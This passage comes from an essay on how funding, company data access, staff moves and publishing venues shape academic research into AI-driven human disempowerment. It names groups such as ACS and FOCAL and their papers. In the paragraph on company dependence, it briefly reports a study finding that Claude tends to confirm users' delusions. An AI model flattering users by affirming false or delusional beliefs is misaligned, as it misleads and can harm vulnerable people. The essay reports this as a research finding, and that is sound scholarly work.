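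This difference may help explain a weakness in several experiments, where researchers interested in what happens to people collected most of their data from machines. Laurito and colleagues had many answers from models but only 13 human judges. The agents in the simulated fishery had no human partners, and Sturgeon's team tested support for human agency with messages written by an AI. Cost can't be the only reason, because $2,700 isn't much for a university. Recruiting people also takes time, and studies of human subjects usually need ethical approval.

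Records of real use are much harder to get. The study of conversations with Claude needed Anthropic's data. Duvenaud, who helped supervise the study, had left the company only 15 months before the paper came out. This may have made the collaboration easier, though that isn't stated in the paper. A professor without such contacts would have had difficulty arranging it.

Dependence on a company could distort research even if nobody interfered with the results. The company decides which questions researchers can use its data to study, and academics who want access again have a reason to stay on good terms with it. Sharma's team did publish findings that reflect badly on Claude, including its tendency to confirm delusions, and released their rating instructions. There is no sign that Anthropic suppressed anything in this case. But studies that a company blocked would leave no public trace, so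 the published ones can't show how often this happens.

Access to data also influences which part of the theory gets tested. Chatbot companies have records of individuals asking for advice, so researchers have studied individuals. Ministries, courts and firms hold the data on whether officials still overrule AI recommendations, and most of them have no tradition of sharing it with machine-learning researchers. Political scientists and public auditors have more experience getting such records, which is another reason to involve them.

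### Funding and departures

The acknowledgements and records show both public and charitable funding. Oberman thanks NSERC, Canada's public funder of science and engineering research, and Coefficient Giving, a charitable funder called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. When ACS announced its first jobs in 2022, it was already fully funded, partly by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic fund concerned with humanity's long-term survival. The Czech register lists *Position* under general institutional support, which universities receive for long-term development, and lists no specific grant.

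Charities set up to prevent global catastrophe prefer to fund research on it. That could encourage academics to describe a loss of influence as an existential risk when "a serious threat to democracy" might be enough. The same charities help pay for the forums where the field discusses its ideas. The Long-Term Future Fund supported the podcast episode on which Kulveit explained his agenda, and a member of Open Philanthropy's staff gave the first keynote at the Vancouver workshop. Much of the field may therefore share any blind spots that a few funders have in common.

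Oberman's paper is evidence against a crude version of this worry. He had charitable support, but he stated that his guarantee covers a single relationship and not a whole society. He left to Kulveit and colleagues the question of whether human institutions could enforce limits on AI influence when the people in them also rely on AI. A researcher who wanted to please a funder concerned about catastrophe might have claimed more. Kulveit already had these interests at Oxford before he founded ACS, which suggests that his agenda came before the funding.

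Small groups are also vulnerable when people change jobs, and Nora Ammann's career is the clearest example. She co-founded PIBBSS and once also worked half-time at ACS as a researcher and research manager. By May 2024 she had moved mostly to PIBBSS, remaining an ACS affiliate. The 2025 paper lists her affiliations as ACS and ARIA, the British research funder. Losing a half-time manager is significant for a group of five, particularly since ACS had described research management as a rare and valuable skill when it was hiring. But she still co-wrote the paper, and she may be able to do more for the subject at a funder than she could in Prague.

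Krueger and Duvenaud kept their university posts while taking on other work. Krueger founded Evitable. His announced talk at the 2026 Berkeley workshop was about pausing AGI and had little connection to his technical papers. Duvenaud spent part of 2025 and 2026 on the workshops and the study of Claude's users.

Academic posts seem to have left both men free to change subject, though colleagues probably do press some assistant professors who turn to public campaigning to keep publishing. It is harder to tell what the technical research lost, but time spent organising workshops or a nonprofit can't go to the theory and measurements that both men think the field needs.

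### What the groups publish and where

The table covers each group's main work on these questions, leaving out most of the technical research that its members do on other subjects.

| Group or researcher | Output | Venue | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACS, with Toronto and Montreal | The disempowerment paper by Kulveit and colleagues | Preprint, then ICML position paper | Argument |
| ACS | AI bias study by Laurito and colleagues | Preprint, then *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* | Experiment |
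| ACS | Work on hierarchical agency and divided principals | Mostly online posts | Unfinished theory |
| Toronto and ACS, with Anthropic | Usage study by Sharma and colleagues | Preprint, then ICML | Record of real use |
| Kasirzadeh, Carnegie Mellon | Decisive and accumulative risk | Preprint, then *Philosophical Studies* | Argument |
| Oberman, McGill, Mila and LawZero | Model of reliance on advice | Preprint | Formal model |
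| FOCAL, Carnegie Mellon | Program games and tests of cooperation | Journals, conferences and preprints | Formal model, experiment |

Reviewed venues have accepted every kind of work in the table except the unfinished theory, which is some evidence against the idea that publishers push these groups towards one method. It seems to matter more that a project can end in a self-contained paper, as an argument, a theorem or an experiment can. A set of measures that somebody has to collect every year for decades doesn't fit that format, and universities seldom promote people for maintaining one. A statistical office or an organisation like Metaculus may be better suited to doing so.

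Universities offer things that AI companies and charities mostly can't. They award doctorates, so they can train people who will still be working on the problem after a particular grant ends. They also give professors unusual freedom to speak. When senior researchers at AI companies signed the Cambridge paper on an intelligence explosion, they did so on their own behalf and not their employers'. A professor can usually criticise an AI company without having to make that distinction, unless her research depends on the company's data.

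A university also puts people from unrelated subjects in the same building, which was one of ACS's main reasons for joining one. But none of the economists and archaeologists at its Prague institute is among the disempowerment paper's six authors.
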